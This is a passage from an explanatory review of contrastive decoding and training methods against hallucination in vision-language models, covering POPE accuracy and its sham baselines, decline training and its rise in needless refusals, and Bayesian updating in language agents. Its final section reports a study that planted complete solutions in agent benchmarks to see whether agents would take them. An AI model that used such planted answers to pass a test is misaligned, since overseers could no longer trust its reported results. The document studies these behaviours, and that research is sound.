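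Random noise seems to make a particularly poor contrast. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several contrast branches in a related method on 96 open-ended questions. Random noise scored 3.15, compared with 3.55 for setting the picture's features to zero.

Roh and colleagues' method is also faster than VCD because its contrast branch has no picture tokens to process. They measured an average of 0.22 seconds per answer for normal decoding, 0.45 for VCD and 0.30 for their method.

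M3ID is unusual in deriving α from an assumption about the evidence weight. Its designers, Favero and colleagues, had found with their prompt dependency measure that the picture's influence fades as an answer grows. They assume that the evidence weight at the t-th token is e^(−λt), so restoring it to 1 requires multiplying by e^(λt), which means

α = e^(λt) − 1

With λ = 0.02, the value M3ID uses for captions, the multiplier doubles about every 35 tokens and reaches 7.4 after 100. M3ID applies the correction only where the model's top token has a probability below 0.3. This leaves unchanged prepositions and other words the model can predict confidently from the text.

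In the original results, M3ID reduced the share of objects mentioned in LLaVA's captions that weren't in the picture. The share fell from 7.4% to 5.5% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 8.1% to 5.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Making the correction too strong made the captions worse. When Favero and colleagues raised λ to 0.1 in the 7B model, the share of invented objects rose from 5.8% to 7.2%, and the share of labelled objects that the captions mentioned fell from 55.0% to 45.5%. In their example of a man beside a dog on a leash, M3ID may leave out the man. If the text alone already gives "man" a probability of 50%, the picture can at most double it, but it can make a surprising word thousands of times more probable, so a rule that rewards only the increase favors the surprising word.

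### Sham methods that do as well

Most of the methods became known for their results on POPE, a test with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the correct answers are "yes". The other questions are about objects missing from the image, which POPE's three versions pick at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear with those in the image. The last version, called "adversarial", is usually the hardest.

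M3ID raised the 13B LLaVA model's accuracy on POPE from 63.8% to 77.5%, and the 7B model's from 64.9% to 70.3%. Gains were smaller when Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reran VCD and ICD on the slightly newer LLaVA-1.5. On the random version of POPE, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.3% with VCD and to 84.8% with ICD. On the adversarial version, it rose from 77.0% to 77.3% with VCD and to 78.1% with ICD.

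In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested VCD, ICD and SID and argued that their improvements came from two causes unrelated to hallucination.

One is a shift towards "yes". On the random version with everyday photographs from the COCO collection, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. VCD raised this to 46.4%, closer to the correct 50%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On an adversarial version with photographs from the GQA collection, the model already answered "yes" too often, at 54.0%. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

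Given only the noised COCO photographs, the model said "yes" 28.2% of the time, so the contrast branch leaned towards "no". Subtracting that branch's scores pushed the final answers towards "yes", which is the effect of the −αb term.

Yin and colleagues invented two sham methods, neither with a contrast branch, to show that such a gain proves little. One adds an instruction to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives accuracy on the random COCO version when the model always picks its most probable answer.

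| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen-VL-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.1% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| SID | 87.9% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Sham: added instruction | 87.6% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% |

The other cause is the cut-off, which matters when the model draws its answer at random. Asked about a mobile phone that wasn't in the picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so a random draw would be wrong 8.8% of the time. The cut-off removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, and the model then always answers this question correctly. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable answer, would have had the same effect.

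Yin and colleagues therefore applied the cut-off alone, with random draws, on the three GQA versions of POPE. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 1.6, 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8, 1.4 and 1.3 under full VCD. The cut-off accounts for a little over half of VCD's gain on the first version and nearly all of it on the other two. But it only partly imitates greedy choice. On the adversarial GQA version, VCD with random draws reached 76.4%, while plain greedy choice reached 80.9%.

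The comparison by Zhao, Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On the adversarial version of POPE, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.6% with beam search, an ordinary method that keeps several candidate answers and returns the most probable one. With VCD, ICD and SID, it scored between 74.8% and 77.3%.

The sham methods support the claim that accuracy on POPE can't distinguish a real correction from a bias that happens to raise the score. This is narrower than Yin and colleagues' conclusion that contrastive decoding doesn't meaningfully reduce hallucination, because a method can have the same score as a sham and still be doing something different.

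M3ID, which they didn't test, shifted answers the other way, towards "no". The older LLaVA models answered "yes" to about 84% of the questions, and M3ID lowered this to 61.8% in the 13B model. The published figures imply that the 13B model's "yes" rate fell from about 70% to 34% for absent objects and from about 98% to 89% for present ones. A simple bias towards "no" would also have lowered both rates, so this gain is open to the same suspicion.

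### Whether the correction favours the right object

*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measures the correction itself. The task is to pick which one of five objects is visible in each of 2,000 COCO photographs. Of the four wrong objects, one often appears with something in the picture, one suits the scene as a whole, one is out of place there, and one is random.

The model answers with a letter, and Chen and colleagues read the scores at that first token, before applying any cut-off. A bias towards "yes" can't help, and no earlier output can influence the result. They also rotated the options so that each object appeared once under every letter.

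Their measure is the contrastive grounding margin. For each object, take the difference between its scores in the two runs:

Δ = ℓ_o − ℓ_d

The margin is then

margin = Δ(right object) − average Δ(wrong objects)

A positive margin means the correction favours the right object, and α times the margin is the average shift in the log-odds. In terms of the derivation above, the margin is (1 − ρ)βe − b, which is the evidence missing from the contrast branch minus any bias the degraded input introduced.

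The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered 71.1% of the questions correctly without a correction. The counts of repaired and new errors are for α = 1.

| Method | Average margin | Margin above zero | Errors repaired | New errors | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
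| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD's correction favoured the wrong objects more often than the right one, most likely because the noise distorts the model's scores. Evidence that survives the noise can't explain the result, because it can only shrink a positive margin towards zero. Misleading photographs are also an unlikely explanation, since AvisC favoured the right object in nearly all of the same photographs.

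Raising α makes the correction larger without changing its direction, so raising it from 1 to 3 helped ICD and AvisC, whose corrections are almost always in the right direction, and hurt VCD. SID repaired the most errors at α = 1, but its mistaken corrections were also large, and at α = 3 it lost more than it gained. A large average margin therefore doesn't by itself justify a stronger correction.

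These results support only part of Yin and colleagues' conclusion. Chen and colleagues agree with them about VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and also confirm that the cut-off improves scores without any change to the contrast branch. But ICD and SID, which Yin and colleagues had dismissed along with VCD, usually pushed this model towards the right object, and AvisC did so almost every time.

AvisC's results on POPE also can't be explained by a bias toward "yes" or "no" alone. In Chen and colleagues' run of LLaVA-1.5-7B, AvisC raised the rate of "yes" answers for present objects from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the rate for absent objects from 8.1% to 7.0%. A bias toward either answer would have moved both rates in the same direction, as happened with VCD and SID, where both rates rose.

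Part of the earlier criticism still applies to the accuracy figures. Chen and colleagues sampled answers from the model's probabilities, so a correction that makes the right answer more probable raises accuracy even where that answer was already the most probable. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable answer, may therefore achieve some of AvisC's 12-point gain without the correction. The margins don't have this problem because they come directly from the scores.

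The methods' results also vary from model to model. VCD's margin was positive in 33.9% of cases for InstructBLIP 7B and 60.8% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. ICD's was positive in 93.6% of cases for LLaVA-1.5-7B but 5.6% for InstructBLIP 13B. AvisC was the most consistent, with a positive margin in at least 92% of cases for all four models. All four are LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP models from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

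### Results on newer models

Roh and colleagues tested several newer models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about scientific figures and general visual reasoning. The models had to answer with a single letter, and whichever letter a model scored highest counted as its answer. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | No correction | VCD | ICD | BUZZY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.5% | 53.8% | 47.7% | 56.5% |
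| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.1% | 61.2% | 58.7% | 63.1% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 61.9% | 62.4% | 57.9% | 65.6% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 52.8% | 55.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 44.1% | 46.5% | 41.7% | 46.9% |

Neither of the causes Yin and colleagues identified can explain these gains, because the questions aren't yes/no and the model doesn't draw its answer at random. A preference for certain letters isn't a good explanation either, because Roh and colleagues also tried correcting only this preference, and average accuracy was slightly lower than with no correction.

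Here VCD helped every model slightly and ICD hurt every one, which reverses their ranking on LLaVA-1.5-7B in CONCOR. The tasks and the models both differ, so it isn't clear which is responsible, but a ranking of these methods evidently doesn't carry over from one setting to another.

BUZZY did best in all five models, which fits the idea that a text-only branch is the cleanest measure of the prior. In these tests the answer options are part of the text, and test writers choose wrong options that sound plausible. Discounting a prior that favours such options makes sense, so the gains may come more from countering misleading options than from correcting neglect of the pictures. Discounting the prior too heavily loses much of the gain. Average accuracy was about 54.5% with no correction, 57.8% when Roh and colleagues subtracted half of the text-only score, and 55.6% when they subtracted 0.9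 of it (α = 9).

They also checked whether the correction depends on the picture. In the cases BUZZY had repaired, they removed the part of the model's scores parallel to its text-only scores. The remaining scores favoured the right answer over the original mistake 80.8% of the time with the real picture, 58.1% with a similar one and 52.3% with a random one. The drop suggests that the remaining scores carry information from the picture. However, these cases were selected because the correction worked with the real picture, so some drop was inevitable.

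Results are also mixed on a task that requires naming the dish in a photograph from 101 options. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that VCD raised accuracy from 53.9% to 57.0% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 17.1% to 19.1% in InternVL3.5-8B, but lowered it from 30.4% to 28.3% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. M3ID changed each model's accuracy by less than two points.

These are all small open-weight models, which is partly unavoidable because contrastive decoding needs the model's scores for each candidate token in both runs. Outsiders can't apply it to a proprietary model that returns only text.

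### Longer descriptions

When a model writes a description rather than a one-token multiple-choice answer, every correction becomes part of the text it continues from. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each in two sizes, describe 200 photographs in detail. With greedy decoding, 49.0% of the descriptions mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the photograph. All three contrastive methods they tested raised that figure, to 54.9% with ICD, 56.6% with VCD and 58.9% with M3ID.

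The averages hide large differences between models. M3ID lowered the figure from 51.5% to 44.5% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the kind of model it was designed on, but raised it from 52.0% to 78.0% in InstructBLIP 13B.

Min and colleagues suggest that contrastive decoding loses its effect in long answers because the two runs become more alike as the text they share grows. M3ID is meant to compensate with a multiplier that grows exponentially, but the multiplier also magnifies any accidental difference between the runs. At λ = 0.02, it would be about 55 after 200 tokens. Magnifying accidental differences could explain some of M3ID's poor results, although the experiment doesn't test this.

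AvisC's reliability in choosing between objects didn't carry over to descriptions either. In Chen and colleagues' test of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 48.0% of descriptions contained a hallucination with AvisC, compared with 46.4% without correction. SID reduced the figure to 39.0% and ICD to 40.2%.

Chen and colleagues traced part of the problem to the text that the methods have already generated. They had the uncorrected model continue openings written with different methods. The hallucination rate in the continuation was 21.3% after the model's own opening, 23.3% after one written with AvisC, and about 22.5% after openings from the other three methods. Contrastive decoding tends to add descriptive words. In a separate experiment, an opening with extra colours and adjectives but no extra objects led the model to invent objects in more of its continuations (32% against 20%). The model also mentioned more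 objects overall, so the share that it invented hardly changed.

### When the right answer is "I don't know"

A model should decline to answer when a picture doesn't contain the answer or the model can't make it out. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that nine models using VCD declined only three times in 21,816 answers about dishes.

That number is weak evidence, because the instructions didn't mention declining to answer and the uncorrected models rarely declined either. A test with photographs and questions from blind people gives better evidence, because the uncorrected models sometimes declined in that test. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B declined to answer 25.3% of the unanswerable questions without a correction and 6.0% with VCD. The rate fell from 23.5% to 12.7% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from 16.3% to 15.1% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

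Telling the model to answer "unknown" when it is unsure doesn't fully solve the problem. If both runs receive this instruction, the model tends to follow it more readily in the contrast run, where noise obscures the picture. The subtraction then removes much of the instruction's effect. This is the −αb term again, with a lean towards "unknown" instead of "no". The cut-off can remove "unknown" even before the subtraction. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the original run without the instruction, it removed the token for declining in all 875 comparisons.

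Giving the instruction only to the original run causes the opposite problem, because it multiplies the instruction's effect by 1 + α. With this setup, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B declined to answer roughly three quarters of all questions about dishes, often without good reason.

Zhang and colleagues' solution uses three runs. Let g be a token's score with the clear picture and the instruction, c its score with the clear picture alone, and r its score with the noised picture alone. The combined score is

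g + α(c − r)

The instruction now counts exactly once, whatever α is, and the contrast applies only to the picture. The cut-off uses g, so "unknown" might pass it.

On the questions from blind people, Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers and justified refusals together. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.8% with no correction, 40.3% with VCD and 50.1% with the three-run method. That comparison mixes the effects of the new formula and the instruction. On the dishes, they separated these effects by giving every method the same instruction. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.5% with the instruction alone, 58.0% when VCD used it in both runs and 58.4% with the three-run method. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B did best with the instruction alone, scoring 40.3%, compared with 36.5% with VCD and 37.9% with the three-run method.

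## How training sets the balance between prior and evidence

Corrections at decoding leave the model unchanged. Its balance between prior and evidence comes from training, and developers can also try to change it there. A good remedy would make the model weight each image according to its quality, instead of favouring images in general.

### Text first, images later

A language model can usually predict many answers from text alone by the time developers add images to its training, so learning to use the images improves its predictions less. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested part of this explanation on models with 2.3 billion parameters.

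In one experiment, every model trained on a trillion tokens, starting with 0 to 800 billion tokens of pure text and then switching to an even mix of text and image data. The longer the text phase, the worse the models did at general visual questions and at reading charts and documents. But a longer text phase also meant fewer image tokens (500 billion with no text phase, 100 billion with the longest), which could explain the decline by itself.

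A second experiment removed this problem by giving every model the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data after its text phase. Models with a longer text phase still directed less attention from text to images, and their layers for processing image tokens were less active. This is direct evidence that the order of training affects how a model handles images, but the experiment didn't measure how often a prior overruled a clear picture, such as one of a blue banana.

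*Let ViT Speak* (2026) also found that models starting from a trained language model gave little attention to the image. It suggests, as a plausible explanation, that training puts less pressure on such models to learn from images.

When the Meta and Oxford researchers kept the image data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, scores improved in every category of visual question, so text isn't harmful in itself.

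### Questions that reward guessing

The usual training loss for an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compares the lowest average loss a model can reach with and without using the image:

lowest loss without the image − lowest loss with it = I(answer; image | question)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. Suppose 1 in 100 banana pictures shows a blue banana and the rest show yellow ones. A model that ignores the picture and gives "yellow" a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.056, while a model that reads the picture perfectly has a loss of 0. If half the bananas were blue, the loss from ignoring the picture would be 0.69, about 12 times as much.

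Loss is lowest when the model uses the image and its probabilities match those of an ideal observer. Ordinary training therefore favors the right balance between prior and evidence, but when guessing without the image is nearly always correct, reaching that balance reduces the loss only a little.

In *Language Bias in LVLMs*, Chen and Li (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with model answers and tracked how much the log-probability of those answers rose with and without the image. The two curves were nearly identical. When they then trained the model to prefer the better of two answers, the log-probability of the preferred answer rose more without the image than with it.

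Chen and Li conclude that the improvement came from text. The image's contribution to the answer is the difference between the two log-probabilities, so identical curves mean that it stayed the same. The model may simply have been learning the style of the answers. In the preference training, however, the image's contribution shrank. Penalising changes in the text-only probability during the first kind of training brought small gains, such as from 35.7% to 37.2% on a test of university-level questions.

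Another option is to remove training questions that a model can answer without the image. In *VisNec*, Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026) scored each training example by how much the image reduced the model's loss, and kept the highest-scoring 15% within each group of similar questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B did as well on ten benchmarks when trained on this subset as on all 665,000 examples, while a random 15% gave 94% of full performance.

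This filter may weaken the prior as well as encourage the model to use the image. In the banana example, the image reduces the loss by 4.6 for a blue banana and by 0.01 for a yellow one. The filter would therefore keep the blue bananas and drop most of the yellow ones, and a model trained on the remaining examples would learn that bananas are often blue.

### When the reward requires looking

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Ye and colleagues used a common version in which the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded correct answers in the right format and varied what a model had to do to produce them.

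In the first experiment, two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B were trained on geometry problems, one with the diagrams and one with grey rectangles in their place. Both were then tested with real diagrams. Accuracy rose from 17.5% to 41.3% after training with diagrams, and to 30.0% after training with grey rectangles. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training with grey rectangles produced 78% of the gain from training with diagrams. The models trained without diagrams had presumably become better at reasoning about geometry, and could apply this to diagrams they could already read. Learning the answer format explains at most part of the gain. On problems where the original 3B model had already given a readable answer, training with grey rectangles still produced about half of the gain from training with diagrams.

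Ye and colleagues then built problems that a model can't solve by guessing. Each shows labelled points on a coordinate plot and asks, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, so the model has to find the right point before it can read the value. As in their paired test, the same question is paired with a second plot that has a different answer. In other pairs, the plots differ only in an irrelevant detail, so the answer should stay the same.

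Researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plots with 8 or 12 points. On new plots with 20 points, its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. Training on grey rectangles instead of plots for 30 steps produced almost none of this gain. When the researchers added captions to the plots that let the model work out the answer, the gain after 30 steps fell from 32.3 to 12.0 percentage points, although the model earned nearly full reward during training. Which skill the model learned depended on whether it needed that skill to earn the reward.

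The encoder and connector were frozen, so the language model received the same vectors for a given plot before and after training. It must have learned to make better use of the information those vectors already contained.

This training didn't reward the model for learning when to give an image less weight, though. The plots always determined the answer and priors didn't help, so the model could have earned full reward by always following the image. Training only on these plots also lowered accuracy on ordinary visual problems from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mix that was one-third plots avoided this loss and kept more than 80% of the gain at finding points.

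Training on ordinary problems can even make a model worse at using images. In two 400-step runs on the geometry problems, this time with a trainable encoder, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on those problems rose to about 44%. But its accuracy at locating named points in paired plots fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

### Abilities that were already there

Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, reduced prior-driven errors without training on images. They wrote descriptions of odd scenes and trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer from the description in cases where it had followed its prior. On three sets of odd pictures, average accuracy rose from 66.8% to 80.4%, and the share of prior-driven answers fell from 31.5% to 18.2%.

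Text can't have taught the model to see better, so it must already have been able to see many of the odd details. But the correct answer in this training was always the unusual one, so the model may partly have learned to favour unusual answers. Ling and colleagues report that it kept its general abilities.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) showed that some models can overcome their priors without retraining. The prompt included up to 32 solved examples before the real question. A question about a three-legged peacock might follow pictures of a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, each with the correct number of legs. The other tasks concerned colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces, and object positions. Where possible, the examples included equal numbers of ordinary and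 altered pictures, and each answer appeared equally often, so the model couldn't gain by copying the most common answer.

With 16 examples, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 27.2 points in Qwen3-VL-235B and 15.1 points in Qwen3-VL-32B, while accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. Four other models of roughly 30 billion parameters also improved. Of the five models this size, Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest accuracy without examples (44.1% on ordinary and altered pictures together) and gained the most, 30.3 points. The Qwen3.5 family is trained on images from the start, so doing this evidently doesn't prevent these errors.

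The examples don't change the model's parameters, and a picture of a five-legged dog contains no information about how many legs the peacock has. A model that couldn't count legs would still get the peacock wrong. Success therefore suggests that the model could already count legs but wasn't doing so. The gains were much less consistent where the models were weak at counting. When they had to count 8 to 16 simple shapes, with no familiar animal to suggest an answer, examples improved accuracy for some numbers and reduced it for others.

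Wang and colleagues also blocked the image tokens that seemed to represent the animal's identity, such as "peacock". With no examples in the prompt, this raised counting accuracy by 14.2 points in Qwen3-VL-32B and 17.9 points in Gemma 4 31B, more than blocking the same number of random tokens did. In these cases, recognising the animal had led the model to the wrong answer.

The examples also show that odd pictures are common here, which should lower the model's prior for the usual answer, so these results don't establish that the examples corrected the evidence weight. If an image favours three legs by 100 to 1 but the prior favours two by 10,000 to 1, the model will answer two, and once the examples have made the prior even, it will answer three with the same weight on the image. Vo and colleagues had found no benefit from similar examples, so the choice of examples or model probably matters.

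Lowering the prior makes models less accurate on ordinary images. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) shows this with medical images. Its prompt told models to assume a particular unusual finding instead of normal anatomy, which was correct for the unusual images but wrong for the typical ones. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and change to the prompt | Unusual images | Ordinary images |
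|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, 16 examples, all tasks | +27.2 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, 16 examples, all tasks | +15.1 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, 16 examples, counting only | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, 16 examples, counting only | +32.6 | −7.0 |
| GPT-5, reversed medical assumption | +51 | −38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reversed medical assumption | +42 | −38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, reversed medical assumption | +9 | −10 |

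The medical prompt mostly replaced one prior with another. Wang and colleagues' examples were far more selective, but the losses on ordinary counting are consistent with the examples having weakened a useful prior in a task where the models' vision was unreliable.

### Learning to decline

Ordinary training pairs every question with a suitable image, so it never covers cases where the image contains no evidence about the question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) adds these cases through a method called support completion. The model trains on each question four times: with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and an image from a different field. It must answer when given the right image and decline otherwise. Before this, a separate stage trains the connector to match questions with the right images.

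Fifteen training runs applied this recipe to ten models. When a question came with an invalid image, the models answered as though the image were valid 45 to 88% of the time before training and 3 to 18% of the time afterwards. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the AI judge flagged more answers than people did. The table shows the averages for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image | Outcome | Before | After |
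|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answered as if valid | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From another field | Answered as if valid | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, but of the same kind | Answered as if valid | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the model also refused answerable questions, at rates from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, which differed only in their random seed. One run of InternVL3-8B refused 44.3% of answerable questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can adjust the refusal rate after training. In one Qwen run, lowering the score of the token that begins a refusal cut unnecessary refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised unsupported answers from about 6% to 10%.

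The wrong and blank images were essential. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained only on valid images, the rate of unsupported answers rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Shorter answers may explain much of this increase, so it isn't clear evidence that ordinary training teaches models to answer regardless of the image. Telling the original model to answer directly raised the rate to 89.9%, perhaps because a short answer leaves no room to mention that the picture is wrong.

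### Blurred images

Most of the gains described above came from clear images, so they can't show whether a model relies less on an image as it gets blurrier. Three training studies used degraded images, but two of them tested for stronger reliance on the image.

*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats a large drop in accuracy under blur as a good sign, because it suggests that the model had been using fine visual detail, and treats falling back on textual priors as a fault. But an ideal observer also falls back on priors when the image is poor, so this measure could rank a model that always follows the image above one that weighs its evidence well.

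In *See First, Answer Later*, Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-VL-2B to describe the visual details a question requires, and rewarded it when a text-only model could answer from the description. They too used degraded images to test whether the model relied more on images and less on language priors.

The blur test of support completion comes closer to what is needed. As valid images became blurrier, the share of questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined rose from 29.2% to 63.0% with the full method, and from 22.2% to 74.8% without the connector stage. The model had trained on blank and wrong images, so some sensitivity to image quality had carried over to blur. Declining more often is the right response to blur, but it doesn't show that the model weighs its prior against the image. An ideal observer asked the color of a blurred banana could still answer "probably yellow". Judging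 whether the model declined at the right point would also require its error rate at each level of blur.

Barua and colleagues' method could show whether training teaches a model to weigh evidence better or only to favour images in general. Researchers would fit the weight the model gives to image evidence before and after training, and a remedy that overshoots would push that weight above 1. Barua and colleagues fitted only released models. A full test would also need ordinary and altered pictures at every level of blur, because a model that had only learned to follow images would do better on the altered pictures and worse on the ordinary ones as the blur increased.

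## Language agents and the results their tools return

An agent can weigh evidence many times in a single task, whereas a model that answers a question about a picture does so once. The agent might search the web, read a file, run a program and then run it again. If the first result doesn't correct a false belief, a later one still can, provided the agent gives each result proper weight and keeps looking.

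### Updating again and again

Suppose an agent believes, at odds of 99 to 1, that a bug is in the file it has just edited. The belief is false, and each test it runs favours the truth by 4 to 1. If the tests are independent, the odds for the false belief after n of them are

odds = 99 / 4^(βn)

where β is the evidence weight. With a β of 1, the odds are still about 1.5 to 1 for the wrong file after three tests, and the agent changes its mind after the fourth. With a β of 0.3, each test counts as only 1.5 to 1, and the agent needs 12.

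With a β of 3.5, the agent drops its belief after one contrary test. That helps when the belief is false, but the agent would also drop a correct belief after one misleading test. After the same misleading test, a calibrated agent would still favor the correct belief by about 25 to 1.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models can do this kind of updating. In one task, a model classified proteins from a series of experiments. The researchers invented the proteins, the experiments and the probabilities connecting them, so they could calculate what the model should believe after each result. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With a code tool, they came close even on problems with no exact formula.

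Current models can therefore update well when someone supplies the prior and the probability of each result. An agent at work usually has neither and must judge for itself how far to trust a test result or a web page.

Agents in a more realistic setting overreacted to new data. In Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, chose batches of experiments in searches for the best protein, catalyst or other product. The researchers tested whether an agent's current estimate predicted the direction of its next change. For a rational agent it shouldn't, because an agent that expects the next result to raise its estimate should already have raised it. If high estimates tend to fall and low ones to rise, the agent is overreacting to new data. If high estimates tend to rise further,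 it is giving its prior too much weight.

All five models overreacted to the results, whether or not the prompt named the chemicals. Their beliefs changed most after the first results, and later changes were closer to the ideal. An AI judge inferred these beliefs from the models' written reasoning, so the estimates are noisy, and noise alone can make a rational agent seem to overreact. The effect remained after Akke and colleagues corrected for this noise.

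Updates can also be too small. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B's early updates were about the right size, but later ones were too small. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people judging the accuracy of an AI system updated in the right direction, but only half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

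### Counting its own words, and not looking

An agent can also go wrong by treating its own statements as evidence. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent loop in which the next belief depends on the previous belief, the memory, the latest action and the latest observation. An ideal observer needs to know its own action to interpret the result, since a search that finds nothing means little if the query contained a typo. But a sentence the agent writes, such as "the bug must be in this file", only restates evidence it has already counted.

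A language model receives its earlier statements and its tools' results as text in the same input, so it can easily confuse them. Suppose the agent with the bug restates its belief before each test and counts the statement as 2 to 1 evidence for that belief. Each test then shifts the odds by a factor of 2 instead of 4, and the agent needs seven tests instead of four. If it counts each statement as 4 to 1 evidence, it never changes its mind. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking may have made a similar mistake when it kept following its earlier reasoning after researchers swapped the picture.

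A confident agent may not test its belief at all. If it puts the odds that it is right at 99 to 1, a single contrary result would lower them only to about 25 to 1, so the test can't change what the agent does. An agent that plans only one step ahead has no reason to run it.

Planning further ahead doesn't help much. Suppose each test points to the right answer 80% of the time, which makes it 4 to 1 evidence. An agent that holds a belief at 99 to 1 would expect four tests to raise its chance of being right by only about a quarter of a percentage point. If such beliefs were actually wrong half the time, the same four tests would raise its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Skipping the tests is reasonable given the agent's confidence, but that confidence is mistaken. Correcting β wouldn't help, because the agent has no new evidence to weigh.

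Agents can fail to explore because of overconfidence, but also because of the past experiments listed in their prompt. The models that Akke and colleagues tested mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but mostly chose experiments close to those already listed. When the researchers removed that history, the models explored again.

### Solutions that agents saw and left alone

Sometimes an agent has already received the decisive evidence. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in three tests of agents. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle email, calendars and other everyday apps, they added a command documented as returning the complete solution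 to the task.

The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning that they had trained further on terminal tasks. The last two columns show how often gpt-oss-120b completed the tasks.

| Test | Saw the solution | Used it | Success without a planted solution | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
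| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

These figures come from a lenient measure, which counted any command that mentioned the solution as using it. On Terminal-Bench, the prompt also told agents to investigate every file they found. Without that instruction or any encouragement to explore, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in only 23% of runs.

Perhaps the agents didn't use the solutions because doing so looked like cheating. A student who finds an answer key during an exam might ignore it for the same reason, so the agents may still have noticed the solutions.

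Engländer and colleagues also tested whether agents left solutions unused because they suspected a trap. They had GLM-4.7 read the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 itself produced each time they saw a solution and did not use it. It found no cases of suspicion, and the agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. The reasoning did not mention the solution at all in 50% of cases for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench and in 99.6% for GLM-4.7 on AppWorld.

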